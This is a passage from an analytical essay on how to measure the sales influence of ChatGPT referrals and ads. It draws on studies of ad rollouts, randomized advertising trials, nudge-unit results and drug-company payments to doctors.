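| How the visitor arrived | Revenue per visit | Chance of a purchase, compared with ChatGPT visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliate link (earns a commission) | $3.59 | 86% higher |
| Search advertisement | $2.09 | 45% higher |
| Ordinary search result | $1.82 | 13% higher |
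| ChatGPT link | $1.47 | – |
| Social media advertisement | $0.43 | 53% lower |

ChatGPT links ranked above social media advertisements and below everything else, although the gap with ordinary search results disappeared in several checks. ChatGPT links supplied less than 0.2% of the shops' traffic. They did relatively better in shops that sold complex products, where advice is presumably more useful.

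These figures describe the visitors each route brings in, and Kaiser and Schulze call their study descriptive. Someone who follows an affiliate link may already have the product in her basket and be looking for a discount code, so her high chance of buying doesn't mean that the link persuaded her. Adjusting for the shop and the device can't remove this problem, because visitors from different routes can still arrive at different stages of their decision.

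The ranking may not have lasted either. Purchases per ChatGPT visit rose over the study period, while the average order got smaller. Von Hoffman (2026), in *ChatGPT's paid traffic is worth far less than Google's*, cites Adobe's figures for September 2026, when visitors from AI services to American retail websites were 90% more likely to buy than other visitors. Adobe had found them 9% less likely in a 2025 report that Kaiser and Schulze cite. People may have become better at using AI advisers, or the advisers may have started to attract people who were closer to buying. Shops' records can't distinguish between these explanations.

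### Advertisements arrive country by country

OpenAI introduced advertisements to ChatGPT in stages. *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026) lists the launch dates. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reports the announcement, and *ChatGPT Ads* (Everything-PR, 2026) gives the date when advertisers could first buy space without going through OpenAI's sales staff.

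| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 January | OpenAI announces a test |
| 9 February | United States |
| 16 April | Australia, Canada and New Zealand |
| 5 May | Self-service buying opens as a trial |
| 4 June | United Kingdom |
| 19 June | Japan and Korea |
| 4 and 6 August | Pilots in Brazil and Mexico |
| 24 August | European Union |

Kaiser and Schulze used this sequence in a second study, *Can Advertising Fund Free AI?*, an October 2026 working paper that is still under review. It covers 1,898 online shops from June 2025 to 22 August 2026. Advertisements reached the EU two days after that period ended, so the 27 EU countries could serve as a control group throughout. According to Rijo, Grips Intelligence supplied the data for free. Both of Kaiser and Schulze's studies therefore depend on one company, which has an interest in showing what its data can do.

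The launch dates help to show whether shops got fewer visitors from ChatGPT's unpaid links once advertisements appeared. Suppose a shop gets 100 visits from these links for every 10,000 from ordinary Google results, both in the United States and in the EU. After the American launch, the figure rises to 113 in the United States and 120 in the EU. The American figure is then about 6% lower than it would have been with the EU's growth. Comparing ChatGPT with Google removes the effect of anything that changes a shop's visitors in general, such as a sale, and comparing the United States with the EU removes the effect of worldwide changes in ChatGPT. Kaiser and Schulze made this comparison every week, within each shop, country and type of device. They never used countries that already had advertisements as controls for countries that got them later.

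Everything-PR reports that unpaid referrals fell by an estimated 5.9% in the first 13 weeks, with a margin of error from a fall of 12.6% to a rise of 1.2%. This result could also reflect no fall. After an adjustment for ChatGPT's faster growth in North America than in Europe, the estimated fall was between 7.2% and 8.4%, but that estimate depends on how well the adjustment captures a difference in growth that is hard to measure. The press release from Schulze's university, idw's *ChatGPT advertising delivers more than six times less value for money* (2026), gives "six to eight per cent" without the margin of error.

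The estimate also averages over people who saw advertisements and people who didn't. Subscribers to the more expensive versions of ChatGPT never see any, and Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the American test began with only some users. If advertisements reduce unpaid referrals, the reduction among people who saw them was probably larger than the estimate.

Advertisements could reduce unpaid referrals in several ways. Users might click on the card below the answer instead of a link inside it, which would be diversion. They might trust the answers less or use ChatGPT less. OpenAI might also have changed how often answers include links in the countries with advertisements. Kaiser and Schulze treat unpaid referrals as a rough measure of ChatGPT's value to its users, but a fall in referrals would mean a fall in value under only some of these explanations. The visitors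 who still came were about as likely to buy as before. Their purchase rate fell by 0.02 percentage points from 2.21%, well within the range of chance. If the cards had mainly drawn away the people who were readiest to buy, that rate should have fallen more.

Changes in record-keeping could look like changes in behaviour. *ChatGPT Traffic Drop Appears To Be A Tracking Problem* (Southern, 2026) reported that several companies' figures for visits from ChatGPT fell sharply in October 2026, apparently because links had started to open without the tags that identify their source. The drop came after the study ended, and a worldwide fault would have affected the EU too. But if a similar fault had reached America first in the spring, it would have looked like an effect of advertising under this method.

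### What 89 cents per visit measures

The working paper's most widely reported result is that, in American traffic, a visit from a ChatGPT advertisement brought a shop $0.89 on average, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a Google search advertisement. The gap comes from how many people bought, since only 0.37% of the ChatGPT visits ended in a purchase, compared with 1.17% of the Google visits. Average order sizes were probably similar, as these figures imply roughly $240 for ChatGPT and $209 for Google.

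idw adds that 82% of the 102 advertisers with complete revenue data recorded no purchase at all from ChatGPT advertisements. That sounds damning, but it may mostly reflect how little traffic each of them got. At a purchase rate of 0.37%, an advertiser with 50 visits would have an 83% chance of selling nothing.

Google's search advertisements returned $3.40 in revenue for every dollar spent. To match that, a ChatGPT click, worth $0.89 in revenue, would have to cost about $0.26. The largest publicly known account paid $1.72 per click, which returns $0.52 for every dollar spent. One account is weak evidence of the market price, but a shop paying close to $1.72 would need repeat purchases from its ChatGPT customers to recover its advertising spending.

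The launch dates play no part in these figures, which rest on attribution and so don't show the incremental effect.

The difference could reverse the ranking. Suppose 1,000 visits from Google advertisements bring in $2,450 and 1,000 from ChatGPT advertisements bring in $890. Many people who click on a Google advertisement have just typed the shop's name, and would have reached it through the ordinary result underneath. If 80% of the Google revenue would have come anyway, the incremental revenue is $490. If only 40% of the ChatGPT revenue would have come anyway, its incremental revenue is $534. I made up these percentages for illustration, but the shops' records don't rule them out. Iannelli and Ai cite large field experiments in which the sales credited to online advertisements differed from the true effect by a factor of ten.

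Clicks on ChatGPT advertisements caused at most 3.7 purchases per 1,000 during the visits themselves, because that was the total purchase rate. Any larger effect would have to come from later visits or from people who saw the card without clicking.

Von Hoffman contrasts the 0.37% for paid visits with the 2.21% for unpaid ChatGPT referrals and calls it a sharp split inside ChatGPT. But the 2.21% appears to come from the 1,898 shops in the launch study, and the 0.37% comes from the much smaller group of advertisers. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences between the shops. The rest is what one would expect if people who click a link inside an answer have just read a reason to buy that product, while people who click the card below have not. The bookshop experiment is much stronger evidence than the shops' records that an advertiser would do better inside the answer, because it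 assigned the two forms of promotion to similar people.

According to the working paper, advertising brings in about $1 a year per free user, while serving that user costs about $5. OpenAI therefore has a reason to consider integrating advertisements more closely into its answers. Schulze told idw that this could make the advertisements more effective but could also undermine users' trust.

### Who sees the advertisements

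Audits of advertising measure exposure, which a study of its effects must establish first. *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa, August 2026) reports results from 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts set up to represent people from different income and racial groups. More than 127,000 conversations produced 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers, or about one for every 35 conversations. Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes the results. Three of the four researchers later discussed who sees these advertisements in a Brookings Institution article, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026).

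The advertisements were clearly separate from the answers and mostly promoted a company rather than a particular product. This fits OpenAI's description of the format, at least in what users can see. An audit of the advertisements alone wouldn't reveal whether an advertiser had influenced the wording of the answer.

Accounts that represented poorer people saw more advertisements. For every additional $1,000 in median household income, the odds of seeing one were about 2% lower. If that holds across the whole range, an account with an income $50,000 higher would have roughly a third of the odds. The audit found no significant relationship with race, but the researchers considered their sample too small to rule one out. The reason for the income pattern is also unclear. Advertisers may have targeted poorer neighbourhoods, or the simulated accounts' conversations may have differed in ways that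 attracted more advertisements.

How often advertisements appear depends heavily on what people ask. SE Ranking, a marketing-software company, asked ChatGPT more than 50,000 commercial questions and got advertisements on 25.94% of them, according to Search Engine Land's *Study*. That is about nine times the rate in the audit, if each conversation in the audit produced at most one advertisement. The two counts used different questions, accounts and probably dates, so neither measures how often a typical user sees advertisements.

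Low exposure makes an effect harder to detect. If an advertisement appears on a quarter of commercial questions, and seeing it raises the chance of buying the product by 1 percentage point, a comparison across all commercial questions would show a difference of about 0.25 percentage points. A researcher who didn't know the exposure rate could wrongly conclude that the advertisement has little effect on people who see it.

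The income pattern also makes it harder to compare people who saw advertisements with people who didn't. If those who saw them have less money, they may spend less, which would make the advertisements look ineffective. Targeting would have the opposite effect. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which bias is larger. Subscribers who don't see advertisements wouldn't make a good control group either, since they pay for ChatGPT and probably use it differently.

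AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Have Begun Showing Up For Logged-Out Users* reported that people who use ChatGPT without an account now see ads too. Outsiders will find these users even harder to track.

### One purchase in two sets of records

Suppose the shoe buyer asks ChatGPT for advice on Monday, and it recommends a brand she hadn't considered. On Thursday she searches Google for the brand, clicks on an advertisement in the results and buys the shoes for 120 euros. The browsing panel would record the recommendation, the search and perhaps the visit to the shop, but not the 120 euros. The shop would record the sale and attribute it to Google.

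Now suppose she had chosen the shoes a week earlier and asked ChatGPT only where to find them in her size. She clicks a link in the answer and buys them. This time the shop credits ChatGPT with a sale it did little to cause. If she had visited the brand's website in the week before, the panel's main estimate would correctly leave her out.

Last-click records can therefore miss an adviser's influence on some purchases and exaggerate it on others, and the two errors need not cancel out. Iannelli and Ai found that clicks on links inside answers accounted for a tiny share of the visits to brands after a mention, so for unpaid recommendations the records could miss much more influence than they exaggerate. Kaiser and Schulze acknowledged in their earlier paper that last-click records understate the role of channels where people discover products. Some of the purchases behind the $2.45 per visit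 that Google's advertisements earned may have started with a recommendation from ChatGPT.

Still, the panel doesn't show large hidden sales. For every 100 recommendations, at most 3.4 additional people visited the brand's website or a retailer's page, counting each person once. In the 973 shops, about 1.6% of all visits ended in a purchase. If each additional visitor made one visit and bought at that rate, there would be one extra purchase for roughly every 1,800 recommendations. The true number of extra purchases could be several times higher, since people who look up a recommended product may be keener to buy than the average visitor, and some will buy after the week ends or in a physical shop. An effect of that size could be worth a lot to a seller whose product ChatGPT recommends millions of times, but a study would need an enormous number of users to detect it, even with random assignment.

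## What large advertising and nudge trials teach about small effects

The browsing panel data suggested roughly one extra purchase for every 1,800 recommendations. Advertisers have tried for years to measure effects that small, often in randomized trials with millions of people, but their estimates have usually been imprecise.

### Why a profitable effect is hard to see

*The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 randomised trials of online advertisements for large American retailers and brokerages. The campaigns cost $2.8 million in total, and most reached millions of customers. Yet in the median trial, the confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. A company whose best estimate was a 20% profit on its advertising could not rule out a 30% loss or a 70% profit.

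An earlier version, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013), shows why with the example of a typical retail campaign. The campaign lasts two weeks and costs 14 cents per person. The retailer keeps half of any extra sales as gross profit, so it needs 35 cents of extra sales per person to earn a 25% return. Average sales over those two weeks are $7 per person, so 35 cents is a 5% increase.

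That is hard to detect because people buy from any one shop only occasionally and then spend a lot. The standard deviation of sales, which measures how much individuals differ, is $75. A few extra big spenders in one group by chance can easily hide the effect of the advertisement.

With a million people in each group, chance alone typically shifts the difference between the groups by about 11 cents. The retailer would probably detect an effect of 35 cents, but its margin of error would run from about 14 to 56 cents. At 14 cents, it would have lost half of what it spent on the campaign, and at 56 cents, it would have doubled its money. With 100,000 people in each group, it would miss the effect about three times in four.

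Only three of the 25 trials could reliably distinguish a return of 50% from breaking even, and none could do so for a return of 10%. Lewis and Rao caution that small firms and new products may be different, since advertising could change their sales by much more.

The effect is still worth having. If the same campaign reached ten million people, it would bring in $3.5 million of extra sales for $1.4 million of advertising, though the seller might never be able to prove that the campaign caused those sales.

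### How many people a trial needs

For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether somebody buys the sponsored shoe, a simple rule gives the approximate number of people needed in each group:

n = 16 p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the baseline rate, the share of people who would buy the shoe anyway, and d is the difference the researcher wants to detect. Both are proportions, so 20% is 0.20 and 1 percentage point is 0.01.

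The term p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. It is largest when half the people buy, because individual choices are then hardest to predict. The difference is squared because random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

The number 16 depends on how sure the researcher wants to be. At the usual 5% significance level, an estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. If the true effect were exactly that large, half of all trials would miss the threshold by chance. If it were 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total, 80% of trials would detect it, and this percentage is called the trial's power. Squaring 2.8 gives 7.84, and doubling that because both groups contribute random error gives 15.7, or roughly 16.

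| Would buy anyway | Buy with the nudge | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 256 |
| 20% | 21% | 25,600 |
| 20% | 20.1% | 2,560,000 |
| 0.40% | 0.42% | About 1,600,000 |

The last row shows a 5% relative increase in a rare event, which is the effect many advertisers hope for. Researchers often measure clicks instead of purchases because clicks are more common and respond more strongly, but sellers ultimately want purchases.

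The rule also explains the earlier null result from the bookshop experiment, which had about 400 people in each version. That was enough to detect a difference of about 8 percentage points, but not the 4.4-point difference between chat placement and search placement.

A recent trial on Facebook was large enough to detect a much smaller effect. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, showed about a million users posts from a racial justice organisation, with or without comments underneath. Comments raised the share of people who engaged with the post by 0.065 percentage points, from a baseline of about 0.5%. Under the rule, detecting an increase that small takes about 190,000 people per group, and the trial had roughly 250,000 in each of its four conditions.

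When the outcome is money, the variance of spending replaces p(1 − p). The retailer with the $75 standard deviation would need about 735,000 people in each group to show that its advertisement had any effect. To show that the advertisement paid for itself, it would have to distinguish 35 cents of extra sales from the break-even 28 cents. That 7-cent difference is a fifth of the full 35 cents, so the trial would need 25 times as many people, about 18 million in each group.

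### What happens without random assignment

Companies have far more data on people who saw an advertisement in the ordinary way than they could ever get from trials. More data reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the bias caused by targeting.

Lewis and Rao give an example in which an advertisement costs half a cent per person and each extra sale earns $30, so the advertisement breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000. They calculate that if the people who see it are 10% more likely to buy anyway than those who don't, this difference will be 600 times as large as the advertisement's effect. That figure is right only if 10% means ten percentage points, which would be quite strong targeting. If it means a rise from 5% to 5.5%, the difference is 30 times the effect, so comparing the two groups is still useless for measuring what the advertisement did.

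*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2014) describes an experiment at the online marketplace eBay, where all three authors worked at the time. In March 2012, eBay stopped paying for advertisements on Microsoft's and Yahoo's search engines for searches that included its name, such as "ebay shoes", but kept them on Google for comparison. About 99.5% of the clicks came anyway, because people clicked on the ordinary result underneath.

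The next trial covered searches that didn't mention eBay, such as "used gibson les paul". eBay stopped advertising on these Google searches in 68 of 210 American regions for 60 days. It chose the regions partly at random and partly so that their past sales matched those of other regions. Sales within a day of a click on a Google advertisement fell by more than 72% in those regions, but total sales hardly changed. Blake and colleagues estimated that the advertisements raised sales by 0.66%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

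An ordinary regression of eBay's sales on its advertising spending gave an estimated return of over 4,100%. Adjusting for region and date reduced the estimate to over 1,400%. The experiment put the return at minus 63%, so eBay was losing about 63 cents of every dollar it spent.

The advertisements did bring in new customers and increased purchases by people who had bought only one or two things in the previous year. But most of the money was spent on frequent buyers, whom the advertisements didn't influence. eBay's results are therefore a poor guide for a little-known brand, which has few loyal customers to waste advertising on. Even in this trial, the estimated effect on sales ranged from about minus 0.4% to plus 1.7%, and 1.7% would be a lot of money for eBay.

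Two teams working with Facebook's data tested whether better methods than eBay's regressions would give more accurate estimates. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018) took 15 randomised trials, set aside the control groups, and tried to recover the trials' results by comparing people who had seen the advertisement with similar people who had not. In half of the trials, the estimated increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of three whichever method they used. Most of the errors were overestimates, but some were large underestimates.

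Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the exercise with 663 trials and more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. They used two methods. Matching compared people with the same predicted chance of seeing the advertisement. Double machine learning used one model to predict who would see the advertisement and another to predict who would buy, then adjusted for both predictions. The table shows the median increase caused by the advertisement, relative to what the same people would have done without it.

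| Outcome | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For purchases, the better method's typical estimate was almost five times the true figure. Both methods usually improved on a raw comparison. They did better with campaigns aimed at new customers than with those aimed at people who had already visited the shop, but they were unreliable even in the best cases.

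Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook holds an auction each time it can show someone an advertisement, and its predictions about that person at that moment help decide the winner. It doesn't keep all of that information, so nobody can fully reconstruct why one person saw the advertisement and another did not. Outsiders have much less data than this team, one of whom worked for Facebook's owner, Meta.

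The Facebook studies tested comparisons between different people, adjusted for their characteristics and past behaviour. They did not test event studies like the browsing panel's, so their results don't show that the panel's estimates are wrong by a similar factor. The main weakness of such event studies is that they can't account for an interest that arises during the conversation.

### Ghost ads

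Random assignment creates its own practical problem. An advertiser may withhold an advertisement from half of all users, but only a small share of the other half ever sees it. Everybody else adds random error to the comparison but no information about the advertisement's effect.

To measure an advertisement's effect on the people who saw it, an advertiser needs to know which people in the holdout would have seen it. The people who saw it spend more time online, and the platform chose them because they looked likely to buy, so comparing them with the whole holdout would give a biased estimate.

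An older solution was to show the holdout a placebo, usually a charity advertisement, in the same places. This costs money, and it fails on modern platforms. If the advertisement is for shoes and the placebo is for a sea turtle rescue, the platform's algorithm will show the first to people who like shoes and the second to people who like turtles, so the two audiences are no longer comparable.

*Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) instead proposes recording when people in the holdout would have seen the advertisement. When one of them opens a page, the platform runs a simulated auction that includes the shoe advertisement. If the shoe advertisement would have won, the platform records a "ghost ad" and shows whichever advertisement wins without it. The researcher then compares people who saw the shoe advertisement with people who have a ghost ad on record.

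On many websites, the publisher can reject the advertisement that the platform selects. The platform would see those rejections in the exposed group but not in the holdout, so Johnson and colleagues also developed a version that runs the simulated auction for both groups before the real one. It compares everyone the platform intended to reach.

Recording ghost ads can greatly reduce the number of users a trial needs. Suppose 5% of users would see an advertisement that raises their chance of buying from 20% to 21%. The rule requires 25,600 such people in each group, so the trial must enroll 512,000 users per group if the platform records ghost ads. Without ghost ads, the researcher has to compare all users, and the average effect falls to 0.05 percentage points. Detecting that effect takes about 10 million users per group if the other users buy at the same baseline rate.

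Johnson and colleagues used the method for a sports retailer advertising to people who had already looked at its products. The advertisements raised the number of transactions by 12%, although such people might be expected to buy anyway. In a later paper, *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017), the same team analysed 432 trials on Google's advertising network, with an average of four million users each. The median campaign raised visits to the advertiser's site by 17% and conversions, such as purchases or sign-ups, by 8%.

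An AI adviser could record ghost ads in much the same way for a card shown below its answer. This is harder when the adviser steers the reply itself, because a steered reply changes what the user asks next. Nobody can then say what the adviser would have written three turns later without the steering.

### When each advertisement finds its own audience

Advertising platforms offer A/B tests to help advertisers find out which of two advertisements works better. A test randomly assigns users to be eligible for one advertisement or the other. The platform's algorithm then selects which eligible users see their assigned advertisement, and it may select different kinds of people for each one. Researchers call this divergent delivery.

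*Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) describes a landscaper with one advertisement about beauty and another about saving water. The advertising platform's algorithm may show the first mostly to people who like crafts and the second mostly to people who care about nature. In the invented figures below, the beauty advertisement gets a better response from both groups.

| | Beauty advertisement | Water advertisement |
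|---|---|---|
| Response among nature lovers | 10% | 8% |
| Response among craft lovers | 2% | 1% |
| Share of its audience who love nature | 20% | 80% |
| Overall response | 3.6% | 6.6% |

The landscaper would see only the last row and choose the worse advertisement. The test correctly measures what each advertisement achieved with the audience the platform gave it, which may be all the landscaper needs, but it doesn't show which message is more persuasive. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues point out in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* that academic researchers increasingly rely on such tests, even though the tests don't truly assign advertisements to consumers at random.

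Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured how common the problem is. They compared the audiences in 181,890 A/B tests on characteristics such as age, gender and the user profile that Meta uses for targeting. Of these comparisons, 22% showed a difference large enough to matter by a common standard. In 3,204 tests that compared an advertisement with a holdout, the figure was 0.16%.

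The holdout tests avoid the problem because Meta puts both groups through the same selection process and removes the advertisement from the holdout only at the last step. Meta also counts outcomes for everyone in both groups, whether or not they saw an advertisement. Most of the researchers work for Meta, which has an interest in defending its tools, but the result is what one would expect from the design.

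Careful settings can make an A/B test more balanced. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance when both advertisements had the same objective, target audience, budget, bidding method and placement, although they found only 20 such tests by other advertisers. Donati and Song followed this approach in their trial of comments. They also showed each person the post only once and asked Facebook to maximize the number of people reached rather than clicks.

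A company comparing two versions of an AI adviser faces the same risk if it looks only at users who received a recommendation. One version may recommend products to anybody, and the other only to people who sound ready to buy. The second would then have higher sales per recommendation even if it persuaded nobody. Comparing all users assigned to each version avoids this.

### A trial with five million users

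Platforms can now run trials that come close to measuring the small effects that matter. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (Rashid and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reports one from a large Android app store in Asia. For 66 days, the store varied how many sponsored apps appeared above the ordinary search results. Half of the more than five million users in the trial saw one, as usual, and the rest saw two to six, depending on their group.

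Showing six sponsored apps instead of one raised the store's advertising revenue per user by 43%. Showing more sponsored apps also reduced the total number of apps people installed from search by up to 5%. Users searched up to 3% more, perhaps because they had trouble finding what they wanted, and daily use of the store fell by up to 2.2%.

An advertiser could easily miss the fall in installs, because its records count only installs from sponsored results. There were 377,000 of those in the trial, compared with 15 million from ordinary results, so a modest loss among ordinary results could outweigh any gain in sponsored ones. Counting all installs captures the diversion from ordinary to sponsored results and shows that total installs fell.

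Every user saw at least one sponsored app, so the trial can't measure the effect of showing one rather than none. It also doesn't show whether the apps people installed were worse. An operator of an AI adviser could still run the same kind of trial and continue it after the research ends. The store did this by letting an algorithm choose the number of sponsored apps for 90% of its users and keeping the other 10% in groups with fixed numbers, as an ongoing comparison.

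### From published nudges to ordinary practice

Advertising trials are large partly because advertisers have learned to expect small effects. Academic studies of nudges used to report much bigger ones. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared published academic trials with 126 trials by two American "nudge units", teams that test small changes to things like government letters and emails. The nudge units' trials covered 23 million people, and DellaVigna and Linos had access to all of them, published or not. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the organisers wanted by 8.7 percentage points in the academic papers and 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

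"RCTs to Scale" attributes about 70% of the gap between nudge effects in academic journals and those in government nudge units' trials to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Suppose a nudge raises the share of people making a choice from 20% to 21%, and many teams each test it with 500 people per group. Chance alone typically shifts the estimated difference by about 2.5 points, so an estimate has to reach about 5 points to be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant results, every published success will overstate the effect by a factor of about five or more, even if every team reports its data honestly.

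Researchers disagreed in the same year about how much of this had happened. Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. For a choice that half of people make anyway, that is about 21 percentage points. They saw signs of publication bias but concluded that nudging works. Maximilian Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, or about 2 points, with a range that included zero.

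Their title is stronger than their result, which left open whether the average nudge has an effect. They also found that effects varied a lot between studies, so some nudges probably work well even if the average one does little. The nudge units' trials found a small average effect that was clearly above zero. These trials are better evidence on the average than either analysis because nobody had to guess at the missing studies.

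The nudge units' average effect is about a sixth of the academic one, mainly because of selective publication. Selective publication can't explain the 38.8-point difference in the AI bookshop experiment, because chance would typically shift a comparison with that many people by only about 3 points. Shrinking that result to a sixth, or about 6 points, therefore isn't justified on those grounds. Selective publication is a more serious worry for small experiments, such as the one in which about 66 people per group bought clothes.

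DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the remaining gap to differences between the nudges, which are hard to apply to AI advisers. A chatbot that answers objections is a much stronger intervention than a reworded letter, but an adviser without instructions to persuade would be weaker than the bookshop's.

Low stakes and close attention do apply to the bookshop study, where everyone had to talk to the chatbot and pick a book, and nobody risked their own money. If only one in ten users of a real adviser got as far as choosing a product, even the full effect of 38.8 points among those users would be only 3.9 points across all users.

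Unlike a letter, an AI adviser could also change in response to the trial. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to get people off their phones at night. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it gave a random group of users more videos in which celebrities told them to go to sleep. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% during the campaign, and the increase lasted for weeks after the videos stopped.

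Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the platform's recommendation system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrities, and that it learned from their response to the reminders and began recommending more celebrity videos. Similarly, if people respond to a sponsored brand during a two-week trial, an adviser that learns from its users may keep recommending the brand after the sponsor stops paying.

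## Whether the influenced choices were worse

A trial with millions of users can show how many a nudge influenced without showing whether it harmed any of them. Suppose a nudge raises a sponsored shoe's share of purchases by 10 percentage points. That figure doesn't show whether the buyers it influenced found a shoe that suited them better than the one they had in mind, bought one that was just as good, paid 30 euros more for the same thing, or ended up with sore feet.

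Medical researchers have the same difficulty with drug-company payments, and they have looked for harm in several ways.

### Generic copies and average drug quality

When a drug's patent expires, other companies can sell generic copies, which contain the same active ingredient and usually cost patients less. A doctor who keeps patients on the brand out of loyalty to its maker costs them money for no benefit. Carey and colleagues looked for this in five major drugs whose patents expired during the Part D study, including the antipsychotic Abilify and the painkiller Celebrex. They tracked the generic share of each drug's supply over the first six months, which rose from zero to about 70% for Abilify. Doctors who had received payments from the brand's maker switched their patients at least as fast as other doctors did.

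That is reassuring, but the test was easy to pass. State laws allow or even require pharmacists to substitute a generic unless the doctor or patient objects. Companies also mostly stop promoting a drug once generics are about to arrive, and payments for three of the five drugs fell to zero at around that time. The result shows that past lunches didn't keep doctors loyal to a brand after the company had largely stopped promoting it, but not how doctors choose while the company is still buying them lunch.

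Carey and colleagues also checked whether doctors prescribed less effective drugs after receiving a payment. They gave each drug in three classes (statins, a type of blood pressure drug and a type of antipsychotic) a single score from published trials, such as the percentage by which a statin lowers cholesterol. The average score of a doctor's prescriptions barely changed after a payment. The margin of error excluded a fall of more than 0.007 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is a typical difference in effectiveness within a class.

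A payment changes only a few of a doctor's prescriptions, so that limit is less strict than it sounds. Suppose 10% of the patients in a drug class take the promoted drug, and a payment raises their number by 2.2%, to 10.22% of the class. Even if the drug were a full standard deviation less effective than the one it replaced, average effectiveness would fall by only 0.0022 standard deviations, too little for the test to detect. The test rules out a broad decline in the quality of prescribing, but the few patients whose prescriptions changed could still have been much worse off.

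A single score also ignores side effects and how well a drug suits a particular patient, as Carey and colleagues acknowledge.

### Survival and discouraged treatments

Carey and colleagues found that after a doctor's first payment for any cancer drug, the doctor's spending on such drugs rose by 8.9% and the number of patients taking them rose by 6.3%. The share of these patients who died within 12 months did not measurably fall, and the margin of error excluded a fall of more than 0.74 percentage points. The newly treated patients had a lower predicted risk of dying, so the death rate should have fallen slightly even if the drugs did nothing.

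Carey and colleagues argue that their result rules out the benefits seen in clinical trials. Immunotherapies, which help the immune system attack a cancer, accounted for two-thirds of the payments. The researchers used earlier estimates of these drugs' effects to calculate that mortality should have fallen by about 2 points. But that calculation holds only if the payments changed every patient's treatment. If they changed treatment for about 9% of patients, in line with the rise in spending, the expected fall is about 0.2 points, which the study could not rule out.

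Their cost calculation is more convincing because it doesn't need that assumption. They used the most favourable mortality figure within the margin of error and still found that each extra year of healthy life cost about $140,000, above the $100,000 that Americans often treat as the limit for good value. Without the adjustment for healthier patients, the cost was about $37,000, so the evidence that the extra spending was poor value depends on that adjustment.

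Another way to test for harm is to start with treatments already known to be poor choices. In *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs*, Mitchell, Dusetzina and colleagues (2023) examined four such treatments in Medicare. Guidelines discourage the first two in the table below, while the other two cost more than an equally effective alternative. The researchers checked whether the patient's cancer doctor had received a payment from the drug's maker in the year before the diagnosis.

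| Use of the drug | Doctor not paid | Doctor paid | Difference, adjusted for patients | Difference within the same doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denosumab, a bone drug, in prostate cancer that still responds to hormone treatment | 31.4% | 49.5% | +17.5 pp | +7.4 pp |
| White-cell boosters with low-risk chemotherapy | 26.6% | 32.1% | +5.8 pp | +0.4 pp |
| Nab-paclitaxel instead of the cheaper paclitaxel | 7.3% | 15.1% | +7.6 pp | +1.7 pp |
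| A brand when a generic or close copy existed | 88.3% | 83.5% | −4.6 pp | +1.2 pp |

The last column compares patients of the same doctor, some diagnosed within a year of a payment and some not. This removes stable differences between doctors, and all four estimates move closer to zero. Only those for denosumab and nab-paclitaxel remain statistically significant.

The denosumab result is the most worrying evidence of harm here. The drug can cause dangerously low calcium and damage the jawbone, and two trials found that a similar drug did not prevent bone problems in these patients. But the estimate is imprecise, ranging from 2.5 to 12.2 points. At least half of the doctors in that group had only one such patient, so they contributed nothing to the within-doctor comparison. That comparison also misses any habit that earlier payments had formed, as do the event studies of prescribing.

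Mitchell and colleagues suggest that clear guidance may protect patients. A prominent list of things doctors should avoid includes the white-cell boosters, and payments made no detectable difference for those drugs. The guidance on denosumab was less direct. Four cases are too few to establish this, but it fits the Munich experiment, in which people rarely chose a gift-giver's product when it was much worse.

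This design avoids the dilution in the study of drug effectiveness because it includes only patients for whom the drug was a poor choice. A study of an AI adviser could do the same by using only requests for which the sponsored product is known to be unsuitable.

### Could the meals have helped patients?

Grennan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for statins, calculating that meals from drug companies probably left patients better off. Their argument has five steps:

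1. Statins do patients a lot of good. Clinical trial data imply about 0.69 extra years of life for an older patient who takes one reliably for five years. Allowing for missed pills and putting a dollar value on a year of life, the team values a statin at $516 a month.
2. Doctors and patients choose as if a statin were worth $368 a month less than that. The team infers this from how prescriptions respond to prices.
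3. Meals lead cardiologists to prescribe more statins in total, about 5% more than they would under a ban.
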